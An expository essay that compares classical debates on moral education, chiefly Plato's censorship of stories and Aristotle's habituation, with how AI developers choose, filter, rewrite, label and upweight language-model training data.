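# Good and Bad Examples in Moral Education, from Plato to Character Education, and What They Teach About Choosing AI Training Data

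## The question, and how children and language models learn from examples

Moral education is the part of upbringing and schooling that aims to shape character, meaning how learners behave and what they regard as good or bad behaviour. Much of it has always worked through examples. Children hear stories of heroes and saints, read about admirable lives at school, and watch the adults around them. They also meet bad examples, which they may imitate, and adults have to decide what to do about them. Philosophers and teachers have argued over that decision for some 2,400 years.

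Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of this question. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes examples of fraud and cruelty as well as patience and good sense. Developers can leave the ugly parts in, remove them or change them, and several research groups have looked to child-rearing for guidance on which to do. How well that guidance applies to models depends on what a learner takes from an example.

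### What an exemplar passes on

Children imitate adults without being taught to. Meltzoff and Williamson, who write on imitation in early childhood, give the example of small children who hold a telephone to their ear and talk to people who are not there. This behavior isn't innate, since a child of the same age in a culture without telephones might bang the object or chew it. Parents don't train it either, and they often discourage infants from playing with the real phone. Children also go after their mother's lipstick and computer keyboard, whether or not they are allowed to.

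The psychologist Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, went further, arguing that people learn most of their behaviour from example, whether or not anyone means to teach it. He added that the company people keep limits what they can learn well. A member of a delinquent gang and a member of a Quaker group, for example, have very different opportunities to learn aggression.

Educators use the word "exemplar" for a person whom a learner copies. Deane and Higgins (2024) cite a broad definition from the character educator Michael Lamb and colleagues, in which an exemplar can be anyone, living or dead, whom we can learn from and "critically emulate". The argument over bad examples requires an even broader definition. Here an exemplar is any person, character (including a swindler in a novel) or recorded act that a learner may take as a model, whether good or bad.

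Teachers have less control over how learners respond to exemplars than they tend to assume. In *How Do We Learn from the Lives of Others?*, Warnick (2006) traces what he calls the standard model of learning from exemplars to Homer. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Athena tells young Telemachos how Orestes won glory by killing his father's murderer, and urges Telemachos to be bold too. The teacher picks the act, points to the reward and invites the learner to copy. Warnick doubts this model because people often imitate with no thought of rewards, and because an act does not become an example of courage just because a teacher presents it as one. In an illustration he borrows from the philosophy of art, all paint is viscous, but a Jackson Pollock painting exemplifies viscosity because it looks so unlike the paintings around it. Similarly, if everyone were as brave as Orestes, Orestes would not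 exemplify bravery. Telemachos might also see the story as an example of something else, such as revenge, or simply killing.

It helps to separate the things a learner can take from an example. Suppose a nine-year-old boy watches an older cousin slip a chocolate bar into a coat pocket and walk out of the shop.

The boy first learns that stealing the chocolate is possible and roughly how to do it. Bandura insisted that learning a behaviour is distinct from performing it. People learn a behaviour, at least in rough form, before they perform it, and they may never perform it at all. The boy could describe the theft accurately and never steal anything himself.

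He may also acquire a disposition to do the thing himself or to avoid it. In Bandura's account, watching another person can loosen or tighten an observer's restraints on behaviour he already knows. They tend to loosen when the person breaks a rule and comes to no harm, and to tighten when the person suffers for it. Therapists use this effect to treat fears by having patients watch other people handle the thing they fear.

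He may also pick up a standard for judging himself if he does the same thing, for instance from whether his cousin laughs about it or looks ashamed. Bandura describes a 1964 experiment in which children watched someone perform a task and reward himself, either only for high scores or for mediocre ones too. Nobody had told the children what a good score was, but when they later did the task alone, they tended to apply the standard they had seen to themselves.

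Dividing what people learn from examples into possibility, disposition and standard fits Bandura's material, although he did not use this exact list. He mainly distinguished between teaching new behaviour, changing inhibitions, and prompting behaviour that people already accept, and he treated standards separately. The threefold division matters because a person can have some of the three without the others. A fraud investigator knows in detail how to cheat pensioners, but has no inclination to do it and judges it harshly. A hypocrite has the standard but lacks the disposition. Anyone who proposes to hide or show a bad example is guessing which of the three the learner will take from it.

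### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, is by far the largest. The model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the real continuation a little more probable. It does this trillions of times. The procedure measures only how well the model predicted the text and never marks passages as admirable or vile.

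Learning to continue text teaches a model more than how to repeat it, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*. To continue a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?", a model needs something like the method of multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference and David secretly wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. *The Persona Selection Model* uses the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way. Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which can continue the speech of a kind nurse or a con artist, depending on which one the opening lines suggest.

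The next phase is midtraining, which is roughly a shorter phase in which developers mix more specialised text, such as code, mathematics and written instructions, with the general text. The term is recent, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. *ReMiT* (2026) says that developers usually prioritise the quality of text over quantity at the same time as they shrink each adjustment to the model towards zero, which helps to consolidate what the model has learned.

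In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to reinforce accurate and helpful replies and suppress harmful ones. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mostly selects and refines one of the many personas the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is even roughly right, developers make the assistant out of the characters in the pretraining text, including the bad ones.

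The training stages differ enormously in size. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of training for an open model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI. They used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and 50 to 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family's post-training, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. A person reading day and night would need tens of thousands of years to read the pretraining text, so anyone who wants to sort it on moral grounds has to rely on software for most of the work.

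Developers select training data whether or not they have a moral purpose, and doing nothing about bad documents is also a choice. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, started with a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, built a mix of about 6 trillion from it, and deliberately repeated some of the better material.

### Five things to do with a bad document

In a forum post, a writer might mock people who pay and explain how he shoplifts. The curator, the person or team that prepares the training data, has five options for handling such a post and can combine them across a collection.

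- Keep it. The model then learns to predict the post as it stands, with the method, the tone and the contempt all included.
- Delete it, which developers call filtering. This is the counterpart of keeping a child away from bad company. It aims at the knowledge itself, though deleting one post achieves little if a thousand crime novels and security manuals describe the same trick.
- Rewrite it. In recontextualisation, a curator (in practice, usually another language model) turns the post into something like a lesson on why shops lose money to theft and who pays for it. The information stays and the contempt goes, with an explicit judgement in its place.
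- Label it. The original words stay, but the curator adds a marker that flags them as harmful. A label supplies a standard of a very thin kind, a bare "this is bad" with no reason attached.
- Outweigh it. The curator leaves the post alone and raises the share of good text around it, by repeating good documents or by generating new ones. Developers call this upsampling. The hope is to affect the disposition, by making decent conduct the more usual continuation.

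Outweighing has gained advocates. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for data curators not only to remove bad text but also to include text that helps people thrive. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the work of Marks and colleagues, raises the concern that much writing about AI features characters like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. The company suggests that developers add better "AI role models" to the training data.

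### Training as upbringing

The comparison with children comes from AI researchers. Anthropic likens a model trained on bad behaviour that nobody asked for to a child who learns to bully, and a model trained on bad behaviour that its instructions explicitly request to a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. The child in the play knows how bullying works but has been given no reason to take it up. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that they "take inspiration from the human learning process" in choosing what to remove, rewrite and label.

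Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the idea of educating a machine to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that engineers build a "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. Turing expected reward and punishment to make up only part of that education. He also foresaw that the teacher might not understand what was going on inside the pupil, which is still true.

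Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the comparison most fully in a short manifesto, *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They object that developers now build a model's abilities first and add values at the end, which they call "lipstick on a pig". They think this order is a historical accident that arose because early models were so weak that nobody needed to worry about their values. They want developers to "raise" a model instead, with values present in the training text from the start.

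Their proposal has five elements. The first is a first-person perspective. The model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the text of the book, and would learn everything else from the perspective of the same lasting "I". The second is lived experience. A lesson on forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship, rather than from an encyclopedia entry that gives only the facts. The third is social interaction. Current pretraining only lets a model observe other people's conversations, so the proposal adds scripted ones in which the "I" takes part as a student, friend or relative. The fourth is a scaffolded order. Developers normally shuffle training documents at random, but this model would start with simple definitions of honesty, go on to historical cases of corruption, and end with hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The fifth is a commitment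 to values from the first token, because they expect skills and values that develop together to be hard to separate.

The plan still includes bad exemplars. In one of the sample texts, the "I" reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data, and notices how one lie required more lies and finally ruined the scientist's reputation. The text presents the vice together with its consequences and a judgement on it.

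Aydin and colleagues ran no experiment and offer the scheme as something to think about. They concede that someone must choose the values at the outset, and that customers may prefer a neutral base model they can adapt to any purpose. Because there is so much text to rewrite, they propose having an existing language model do it. Users can trick such models into misbehaving, but they argue that nobody would be trying to trick this one while it rewrote the text. Even so, any mistakes it made without being tricked would end up in the new model's training data. They warn against relying too heavily on the analogy, but defend it because humans are the only example anyone has of bringing a general intelligence to hold human values.

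A further problem, according to Drechsler and Plump, is that nobody could easily check what values a raised model had absorbed. They propose writing some values down as ranked rules for a separate program to apply. In their demonstration, protecting life ranks above telling the truth, so when an attacker asks where someone is, the program favors lying but still records the lie as a breach. The rules provide a standard for judging acts that does not come from examples. But the standard works only if the situation is first classified correctly, which they admit their program cannot do.

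### Four positions

The older debate, about children, has produced four main positions. Plato wanted to shield the young from all bad exemplars, at least until they could judge them. Aristotle emphasized practice, and held that people become just or brave by repeatedly doing just or brave things. Plutarch defended exposure to bad examples when a guide helps the reader, and Milton, much later, defended it as a test that virtue has to pass. Rousseau and Kant distrusted even good examples as a foundation for morality. They belong to a line of critics who, as Warnick recounts, see imitation as a betrayal of the learner's own reason.

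They disagree about whether knowing about a vice breeds an inclination to it, and so about whether to hide the shoplifter from the boy or let him learn to recognise a thief. They also disagree about whether a learner must have good habits before reasons can help, and whether habits formed without reasons are worth much. This second disagreement stems from another, about the goal of moral education. A well-chosen set of examples might produce reliable good conduct, but if the learner must also act well for the right reasons, copying can at best be a beginning. Finally, they disagree about authority, since each of these methods puts somebody in charge of what the learner sees or does.

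Developers can investigate such questions by training two copies of a model on different text and comparing them, and some have started to. Teachers have never been able to compare two upbringings of the same child.

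## The case for shielding: Plato's control of stories

The oldest full argument for shielding is in Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930). In it, Socrates and two younger men, Glaucon and Adeimantus, design an imaginary city to find out what justice is. The city needs soldiers, whom Socrates calls guardians, but men fierce enough to fight off enemies may turn on their fellow citizens. Well-bred dogs are gentle with people they know and savage with strangers, so gentleness and fierceness can be combined, but Socrates thinks this takes upbringing as well as breeding. Upbringing begins with stories, since children hear fables before they are old enough for exercise (377a; scholars cite Plato by the page numbers and letters of a sixteenth-century edition).

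### Why the stories have to change

Socrates argues that a young child takes whatever stamp anyone presses on it (377b), and that opinions formed at that age tend to be permanent (378d-e). Mothers and nurses therefore shape a child's soul whenever they tell a story, and at present they tell whatever stories they know. Socrates wants the city's founders to review these stories, reject most of them, and have mothers and nurses tell only the good ones (377c).

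That premise alone would not justify cutting Homer, because an adult could explain the stories. Some Greeks of Plato's time did so by reading the gods' quarrels as allegories. Socrates rejects this because the young cannot tell what is allegory from what is not (378d). A child who hears that Hephaestus's father threw him out of heaven for protecting his mother learns that fathers do such things, and learns the deeper meaning too late. Anyone who prefers guided exposure has to answer this objection, because guidance helps only a learner who can separate the story from the comment on it.

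According to McAleer's *Blueprints for a Platonic Utopia*, a commentary on these books, Socrates objects to what he calls true falsehoods, meaning falsehoods about the most important things, rather than to every story that is literally untrue. The race between a tortoise and a hare never happened, but the story does no harm. A true story, however, might be unfit for children. Hesiod told how the god Cronos attacked his father Uranus, and Socrates says that even if this happened, nobody should tell it lightly to the young (378a). He would prefer that nobody tell it at all, but if some rite required it, very few people should hear it, under an oath of secrecy and after sacrificing a huge animal that hardly anyone could obtain.

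The Cronos story is dangerous because it supplies an excuse. A young man who took revenge on his father could say that he was only following the greatest of the gods (378b). Socrates returns to this at the end of his list, saying that people go easy on their own wrongdoing once they believe that the children of gods do the same (391e). The hearer learns to judge himself by a lower standard because of who did the deed. In his notes, Shorey calls the excuse a commonplace of ancient literature and quotes Augustine, who remarked some eight centuries after Plato that worshippers of such gods paid more attention to what Jupiter did than to what Plato taught.

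This explains why Socrates would accept either of two changes to the poets' story that Theseus, a son of Poseidon, went out to carry off women by force. They must deny either that he did it or that he was a god's son (391c-d). A poet may also keep stories of divine punishment if he adds that the sufferers deserved it and were better for it (380a-b). So the programme includes rewriting as well as deletion.

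Socrates sets two rules for stories about the gods. The gods must cause only good things (379b-380c), and they must never change shape or deceive anyone (380d-383a). Under the second rule, mothers must stop frightening children with tales of gods who prowl at night in disguise, since such tales slander the gods and make the children cowards (381e). From stories about heroes, Socrates removes whatever might teach guardians to fear death, wail, laugh helplessly, insult their commanders, overeat or take bribes. He strikes out the lines in which the dead Achilles says he would rather be a poor man's serf than king of all the dead (386c), because a soldier ought to fear slavery more than death. He says that the more poetic such lines are, the less suitable they are for boys (387b).

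### One cut in detail

When Achilles learns in the *Iliad* that his friend Patroclus is dead, he takes up black dust in both hands and pours it over his head. Later he lies awake, turning from his side to his back to his face, then gets up and wanders along the shore. Socrates asks Homer to leave all this out (388a-b). He argues that a good man does not think death a terrible thing for another good man and depends on other people less than anyone else does, so he will bear the loss calmly (387d-e). A boy who hears that the son of a goddess behaved like this, and does not laugh at it, will see no reason to restrain himself and will end up chanting laments over small misfortunes (388d).

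Socrates still keeps lamentation in the stories, but he moves it to characters whom the boys do not admire. He gives it to women, though not to the best of them, and to inferior men, so that the guardians will look down on it (387e-388a).

Plato wants admired characters to show endurance. His example, which comes a little later in a discussion of self-control, is Odysseus striking his breast and telling himself, "Endure, my heart, for worse hast thou endured" (390d). In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus says this at night, home in disguise, when he longs to kill his disloyal maids but holds back. The line is well chosen because Odysseus feels as strongly as Achilles does, so the boy sees someone master a feeling, which is more useful to him than seeing a hero who has none.

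Shorey, who is usually quick to defend Plato, complains several times in his notes that Socrates is unfair to Homer. Socrates charges Achilles with greed for accepting gifts from Agamemnon, though in Homer Achilles hardly cares about them. He also finds impiety in a speech about a lock of hair that Shorey thinks innocent enough in context. Socrates judges the lines one by one, as anyone does who searches a long text for objectionable passages, but a line can mean something quite different within the poem. Socrates would presumably answer that small children do not take in the whole poem either.

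### Speaking as the villain, and living among ugly things

Socrates next asks how poets should tell their stories, and he worries about imitation, by which he means speaking as somebody else. His example is the start of the *Iliad*, where Homer first reports in his own voice that the priest Chryses came to beg for his daughter, and then talks as if he were Chryses (393a-b). Socrates would let guardians play brave and sober men but not cowards, drunks or madmen, because imitations kept up from youth settle into habit and second nature, in body, speech and thought (395c-d). He says a decent man telling a story will be embarrassed to take on a scoundrel's voice, except as a joke (396c-e).

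*Plato's Republic and Censorship in Philosophy and Poetry* (Costigan, 2009) notes that the Greeks mostly heard poetry in public performance, usually with music. It draws on the classicist Eric Havelock, who argued that they memorised poetry by identifying with the characters, using their lungs, tongue and limbs. Scholars have raised many objections to Havelock's larger history of how Greek culture moved from speech to writing, but his account of memorisation helps explain Plato's fear, which may seem exaggerated to people who read novels in silence. A boy who recited Achilles' speech had to take on the role of Achilles while he spoke. Pretraining is more like recitation than silent reading, since the model has to predict every speaker's words.

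Socrates says the guardians must know about mad and bad men and women, but must not do or imitate anything of the kind (396a). Plato, then, mainly wants to prevent the young from admiring vice or rehearsing it. The most gifted performer, who can imitate anything, would be honored with myrrh and a garland of wool and sent to another city (398a).

Socrates then extends the control to tunes and rhythms, and then to painting, weaving, furniture and buildings. McAleer points out that the rules on music are important, since babies respond to music before they understand words, and suggests listening to "Hey Jude" in a minor key to hear how much the key matters. Socrates compares children who grow up among ugly things to animals grazing in a poisonous pasture. They eat a little every day from many plants, and without noticing they build up a great mass of evil in their souls (401b-c). Good surroundings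 also influence children without their noticing, like a breeze from a healthy region (401c-d).

This differs from the argument about Cronos, where a single story does harm by supplying an excuse. In the pasture image, no single plant matters much and the child is not copying anyone in particular, so a censor who removed only the worst items would achieve little. A child in good surroundings acquires taste, enjoying fine things and hating ugly ones before he can say why. When he learns the reasons, he welcomes them as something he already knows (401e-402a). Greek tied taste to morals more closely than English does because, as McAleer notes, *aischros* means both "ugly" and "shameful". Aristotle also wanted to limit what children see and hear.

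### The judge who learns late

Children raised this way might be naive about other people. Glaucon raises a version of this worry when he suggests that the best judges have mixed with every sort of person, just as the best doctors have treated great numbers of people, healthy and sick (408c-d). Socrates replies that the cases differ. A doctor benefits from having had many diseases himself, because he treats bodies with his mind, which can be sound when his body is not. A judge, however, judges other people's souls with his own. If he had grown up among criminals and committed every crime himself, he would know a lot about crime, but he would have corrupted the soul he judges with (408d-409a).

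Socrates concedes that decent people are naive when they are young, and that crooks fool them easily because they have no patterns in themselves that match what the crooks feel (409a-b). The judge must therefore be old, and should learn about injustice late, through long study of it as "an alien thing in alien souls", never by finding it in his own (409b-c). A man with a criminal past is a worse judge than he appears. He is sharp about people like himself, since he only has to consult himself, but stupid about good people, because he distrusts them at the wrong moments and cannot recognise an honest character. He passes for clever because he meets more bad people than good ones (409c-d). Socrates concludes that a vicious person can never know both vice and virtue, while a virtuous person, with education, comes to know both (409d-e).

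Plato's portrait of the cynic is convincing, and people like his judge do exist, such as fraud investigators. Plato accepts that someone like the judge can know about a vice without being inclined to it. He insists only that the person's inclinations be settled before they learn about the vice.

The supposed advantage of virtue over vice is harder to defend. Socrates says that the good youth misreads crooks, and the crook misreads honest people, because each has no pattern of the other's character in himself. If study can make up for what the youth lacks, it is not clear why it can't do the same for the crook. Plato might reply with his comparison with reading. Someone who knows the letters can also recognise their reflections in water (402b), and perhaps someone who knows what honesty is can recognise a distorted copy of it, while a person who has seen only distorted copies cannot work out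 what the original is like. But this makes spotting vice sound easier than it is, since swindlers try to look honest. Shorey quotes the novelist George Eliot at this point, who thought that the higher nature learns to understand the lower only through "a good deal of hard experience".

Socrates also says little about where the late knowledge comes from, though he does have the city test its young guardians. It leads them into frightening situations and then into pleasures, much as trainers lead colts up to noise to see whether they shy, and it makes rulers only of those who keep their composure (413c-414a). In a later work, Plato has a speaker suggest supervised drinking parties as a test of character. So shielded children do meet temptation, though they don't meet an admired figure who has given in to it. This only partly answers the charge of naivety. It shows that the naivety need not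 last, but it relies on a whole city to keep swindlers away from the young in the meantime, and in an ordinary town a future judge would meet them decades too early.

### Why adults are not safe either

The argument so far depends on what children cannot yet do. But in Book X of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates say that the heaviest charge against poetry is that it harms even good adults, with very few exceptions (605c).

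When a hero on the stage weeps and beats his breast, the best people in the audience enjoy weeping with him, and they praise the poet who moves them most. But when they suffer a loss of their own, they take pride in keeping calm and would be ashamed to behave like the hero (605c-e). Socrates explains that they enjoy the weeping because it satisfies a part of the soul that craves it, which decent people normally restrain. In the theatre the better part of the soul relaxes its guard, because the sorrow is someone else's and the pleasure seems harmless (606a-b). But once people have strengthened their pity on the troubles of others, they find it hard to restrain in their own (606b). Comedy has the same effect. A man who laughs at jokes he would be ashamed to make becomes a clown at home without noticing (606c). Socrates says the same of lust and anger (606d).

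The spectator in this argument knows what is fiction and would not defend the hero's conduct if asked, but this knowledge doesn't protect him. This claim is much stronger than the one about children, and it depends on the factual premise that people strengthen a feeling by indulging it. One could just as well suppose that they go home calmer, and many readers have taken Aristotle to mean something like this when he wrote about tragedy. The claim also raises a problem about the good judge, since his study of injustice late in life is safe only if he takes no pleasure in it. Plato could accept that condition, because a judge who hears evidence of a crime is not there to enjoy himself.

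Socrates says that knowing what imitative poetry really is works as an antidote to it (595b). He then admits only hymns to the gods and praise of good men into the city (607a), but almost at once offers to reconsider. Poetry may return if someone can defend it in verse, or if its admirers can show in prose that it is useful as well as pleasant (607c-d). If they fail, he will repeat his own argument to himself like a charm whenever he listens to poetry. He compares this to a man giving up a love affair that is bad for him (607e-608a). The defenders bear the whole burden of proof, but the invitation is real, and Plutarch later took it up.

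### Writing new stories

Plato returned to the problem in his *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), in which three men discuss legislation as they walk across Crete. One of them, an unnamed Athenian, asks what children should read once they have learned how. Some people make boys learn whole poets by heart, and others give them anthologies (810e-811a). The Athenian distrusts both methods. He argues that every poet has written much that is good and much that is bad, so wide reading is dangerous for children (811b).

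Clinias, the Cretan, asks what pattern the official in charge of education should follow. The Athenian replies that, by a stroke of luck, they already have one in their own conversation since dawn. He finds that it resembles a poem and suits the young better than anything else he has read or heard. The official should have teachers teach it, and should look for similar material in verse, prose or unrecorded talk and have it written down (811c-e). Teachers must learn and praise these texts, and the official should not employ any who won't (811e-812a).

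The *Republic* mostly curates by listing what to remove, whereas the official in the *Laws* has a sample of good text and looks for more like it. Plato supplies the sample himself. *Appendix. Plato's Self-Disclosures* follows the scholar Gaiser in reading both this passage and a later one as Plato's view of his own work. In the later passage, the Athenian tells visiting tragedians that "we also according to our ability are tragic poets" (817b). On this reading, Plato wanted his dialogues to replace poetry.

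Plato's dialogues are a strange choice of reading for shielded children. Early in the *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues in his own voice that injustice is to a person's advantage, and Plato later quotes many of the lines of Homer that Socrates wants to remove. A teacher who taught the *Republic* would be using guided exposure.

### Whether Plato meant it, and who could do it

Such mismatches have led some readers to doubt that Plato meant the programme literally. Costigan argues that Plato hid a defence of poetry in the form of the dialogue, because Socrates' companions agree to the censorship without understanding it. Adeimantus thinks he is banning stories because they are false, when he is really banning them because they are "fault-worthy", or socially harmful. The best evidence for this is Socrates' wish that elders could persuade children that no citizen has ever quarrelled with another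 (378c), which shows little concern for truth. But Socrates says openly that he would suppress the story of Cronos even if it were true, so he is not concealing his reasons. Costigan's example of Glaucon's confusion also comes from the comparison between guardians and dogs, not from anything Glaucon says about poetry.

McAleer reads the programme as serious philosophy of education whose point is that people should test inherited stories by reason and give up any that fail, even ones they love. On this reading, the particular cuts are secondary. McAleer adds that most people who value free speech still don't think every film suits every age. The *Laws* also supports a fairly literal reading, because in it Plato, late in life, again proposed to control what children read. He did so through a different speaker, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* treats as his spokesman.

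Political objections to censorship aside, a literal programme needs someone who knows what to cut. Socrates is careful about this once. He would like to ban stories about ordinary men in which the unjust are happy and the just are wretched, but he holds off because he and his companions are still trying to settle whether justice pays (392a-c). He is less careful elsewhere. He derives his rules about the gods from the premise that they are good, and as McAleer notes, he never considers that there might be no gods, or that a god might have a good reason to lie. Yet he lets the city's rulers lie for its benefit (389b), and he hopes that the rulers themselves, who would supervise the stories, will believe a "noble lie" about where the citizens came from (414b-c).

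The first curators are also a puzzle, because they will have grown up with the stories they want to suppress. Socrates says that he has loved Homer since he was a boy (595b) and blames his upbringing for it (607e), yet Plato presents him as the right person to judge these stories. Either early stories do not always leave a permanent mark, or Socrates is a rare exception and the city will have trouble finding other curators. In the *Laws*, after hearing the plan for the model text, Clinias says that it is hard to be sure whether they are right, and the Athenian replies that this will probably become clearer when they get to the end.

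## The case for practice: Aristotle on habituation

Aristotle spent about twenty years at Plato's school, and he agreed with Plato that moral education has to begin in early childhood. But Plato's plan for young children is mainly about what they hear, and Aristotle put more weight on what they do. In *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), he argues that people develop good character much as they learn a craft, by practising. The usual English name for this is habituation.

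### Becoming just by doing just acts

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of virtue, or human excellence (II.1, meaning book II, chapter 1). Intellectual virtues come mainly from teaching. They include practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a situation calls for and why. Virtues of character, such as courage, justice and temperance (moderation in bodily pleasures), come from habit.

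Aristotle argues that nobody has virtues of character by nature, because training cannot change what a thing does by nature. A stone naturally falls, and throwing it upward ten thousand times will not teach it to rise. People have eyesight before they use it, but they acquire virtues by exercising them, just as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre.

Practice can also make people worse. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why pupils need a teacher. Similarly, people who face danger become brave or cowardly depending on how they behave. On this account, the boy who watched his cousin steal a chocolate bar is most at risk once he starts stealing himself.

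Someone who runs from everything becomes a coward, and someone who walks into every danger becomes rash, so courage lies somewhere in between (II.2). Aristotle thinks no rule can fix the right point in advance. Practising courage therefore means judging what suits each occasion, as doctors and navigators do, rather than repeating one movement.

### Doing a just act before being just

Aristotle sees that this looks circular (II.4). People who do just acts would seem to be just already, as people who write grammatically would seem to know grammar already. He replies that someone can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone else told them what to write. They know grammar only when the sentence comes from their own knowledge of it. Similarly, a girl who divides a cake fairly because her father told her to has done something just, but she isn't yet a just person.

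Virtue also requires more than a craft does. A well-made table is a good table whatever the carpenter was thinking, but a person can do a just act without acting justly. Aristotle sets three conditions for acting as a virtuous person acts. The person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Masi (2025), in *Habit, Choice, and Action*, takes the first condition to mean awareness of the circumstances. On Masi's reading, a person chooses a just act for its own sake when they do it because it is good for the community rather than to avoid punishment.

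Aristotle says that knowledge counts for little here and the other two conditions count for everything. People come to meet those two, he says, by often doing just and temperate acts. He compares people who discuss virtue instead of practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but do nothing the doctor ordered.

Scholars disagree about what the puzzle is. Most think Aristotle is asking how a learner could do virtuous acts at all, if only virtuous people can do them. *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021) argues that he is answering someone who thinks virtue is nothing more than doing virtuous acts, and who therefore sees no need for practice. On both readings, his answer relies on the difference between doing what a just person does and doing it as a just person does it. A learner can do the first with help from a parent or teacher, so nobody can judge a learner's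 character from a single good act.

### Pleasure, pain and the limits of argument

What people enjoy is better evidence of their character than what they do (II.3). Suppose two children both leave the chocolate on the shelf, one happily and the other resentfully. Only the first is temperate. Aristotle thinks people do wrong because it is pleasant and avoid doing right because it is painful, so a good upbringing has to train these feelings as well as conduct. He credits Plato with this point. Aristotle also thinks a good person feels pleasure and pain at the right things and at the right times, so he rejects the idea that virtue means having no strong feelings.

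This is also why Aristotle expects little from argument. If arguments were enough to make people good, he says, the people who supplied them would have earned huge fees (*Ethics* X.9). Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble, or admirable in conduct, but they do nothing for most people, who behave well from fear of punishment and have never known the pleasure of acting nobly. Someone who lives by his emotions will not listen to an argument against them, and wouldn't understand it if he did. Aristotle concludes that habit has to prepare the learner's soul first, the way soil is prepared to feed a seed.

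Aristotle therefore wants laws to govern upbringing and to keep governing adults, who must continue practising. A father's orders lack the necessary force, and people resent anyone who opposes their impulses but do not resent the law in the same way. He does see an advantage in private education, because a parent can fit the training to the child, just as a boxing coach doesn't teach every pupil the same style.

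Aristotle's argument has a gap. He claims that badly raised people cannot follow moral argument, but he supports this psychological claim mostly with observations his audience would have shared. He also hedges it, saying that removing ingrained traits by argument is "hard, if not impossible".

### From "the that" to "the because"

Habit gives learners a starting point for understanding reasons. Aristotle says that students of ethics need a good upbringing because they start from the fact that certain actions are good (I.4). If that is plain enough to them, they do not need to know why at the beginning. He then quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who understands everything himself first, the man who takes good advice second, and the man who can do neither last.

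Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, made this passage the centre of the modern discussion. He translates Aristotle's terms literally, as "the that" and "the because". Someone with "the that" knows that a particular act is noble or just in particular circumstances, while someone with "the because" also understands why and can work out what to do in new circumstances, which takes practical wisdom. According to Burnyeat, learners acquire "the that" by drawing a general attitude from many scattered cases, and no rule fully captures this attitude.

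Learners also have to act. Burnyeat's example is a child who hears from adults that sharing is just. The child may believe it, but only on trust. By sharing, and coming to enjoy it, the child finds out that the adults were right and can say "I have learned that it is just to share" in a fuller sense than before. The child still can't explain why sharing is just, and so does not yet have the virtue. The reasons come later and explain something the learner already cares about. Developers have begun to test whether language models can manage with good acts alone or need the reasons too.

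Critics have attacked Burnyeat for giving pleasure the main role in habituation. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, reports the opposing view of the philosopher Howard Curzer, who thinks habituation works mainly through punishment, the threat of it and, later, shame. Curzer points out that virtuous acts are often unpleasant even for virtuous people. Aristotle admits this about courage, and in Book 10 he promises only that a temperate life will stop being painful once it is customary, not that it will become enjoyable.

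Vigani replies that Curzer conflates punishment and shame. A child who fears punishment is responding to an external threat, whereas a child who feels ashamed of forgetting to say thank you already accepts that they should have said it. Jimenez (2020), in *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, similarly treats shame as the motive that connects a learner's early acts with the virtue they acquire later. Shame seems a more plausible motive than either pleasure or punishment alone, because it explains why a child would keep practicing before they enjoy it.

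In *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, Hampson questions whether learners need good motives when they start. She argues that practice can change what they want, because people learn something by performing an act that they would not learn by watching it. If she is right, no number of good examples could fully replace practice.

### Is habituation just repetition?

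Some readers have taken habituation to be a kind of drill, in which children repeat good acts until the acts become automatic, and learn to reason later. This leads to what the philosopher of education R. S. Peters called the paradox of moral education. A virtuous adult is thoughtful and acts for their own reasons. It is hard to see how years of thoughtless repetition could produce such a person, and the repetition might well prevent a child from becoming one.

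In a classic paper of the 1970s, Sorabji argued that habituation is not mindless, because the learner has to assess each situation and see what it requires. Curzer (2023) likewise warns against modelling virtue on hammering. He thinks cabinet-making is a better comparison because learners have to form habits of perception, feeling, desire and choice as well as action.

Curzer nevertheless keeps habituation strictly apart from teaching, which on his view includes telling a learner that an act is the right one. He compares habituation to preparing the soil and teaching to sowing, which farmers do as separate jobs, one after the other. Vigani objects that Aristotle wants habituation to continue in adulthood, so any teaching must happen alongside it. Aristotle also says that learners need teachers, but if habituation were mere drill, they would need only someone to enforce it.

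Vigani then considers the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", chosen because it looks as mindless as a good habit could be. Parents start by saying the words themselves, often before the child can talk. Later they repeat the child's request with "please" added. After that they only ask "What do you say?", and eventually they just raise an eyebrow or wait. Nobody has explained anything, but the child has to work out what is missing and supply it. Vigani concludes that building a habit can exercise a child's judgement.

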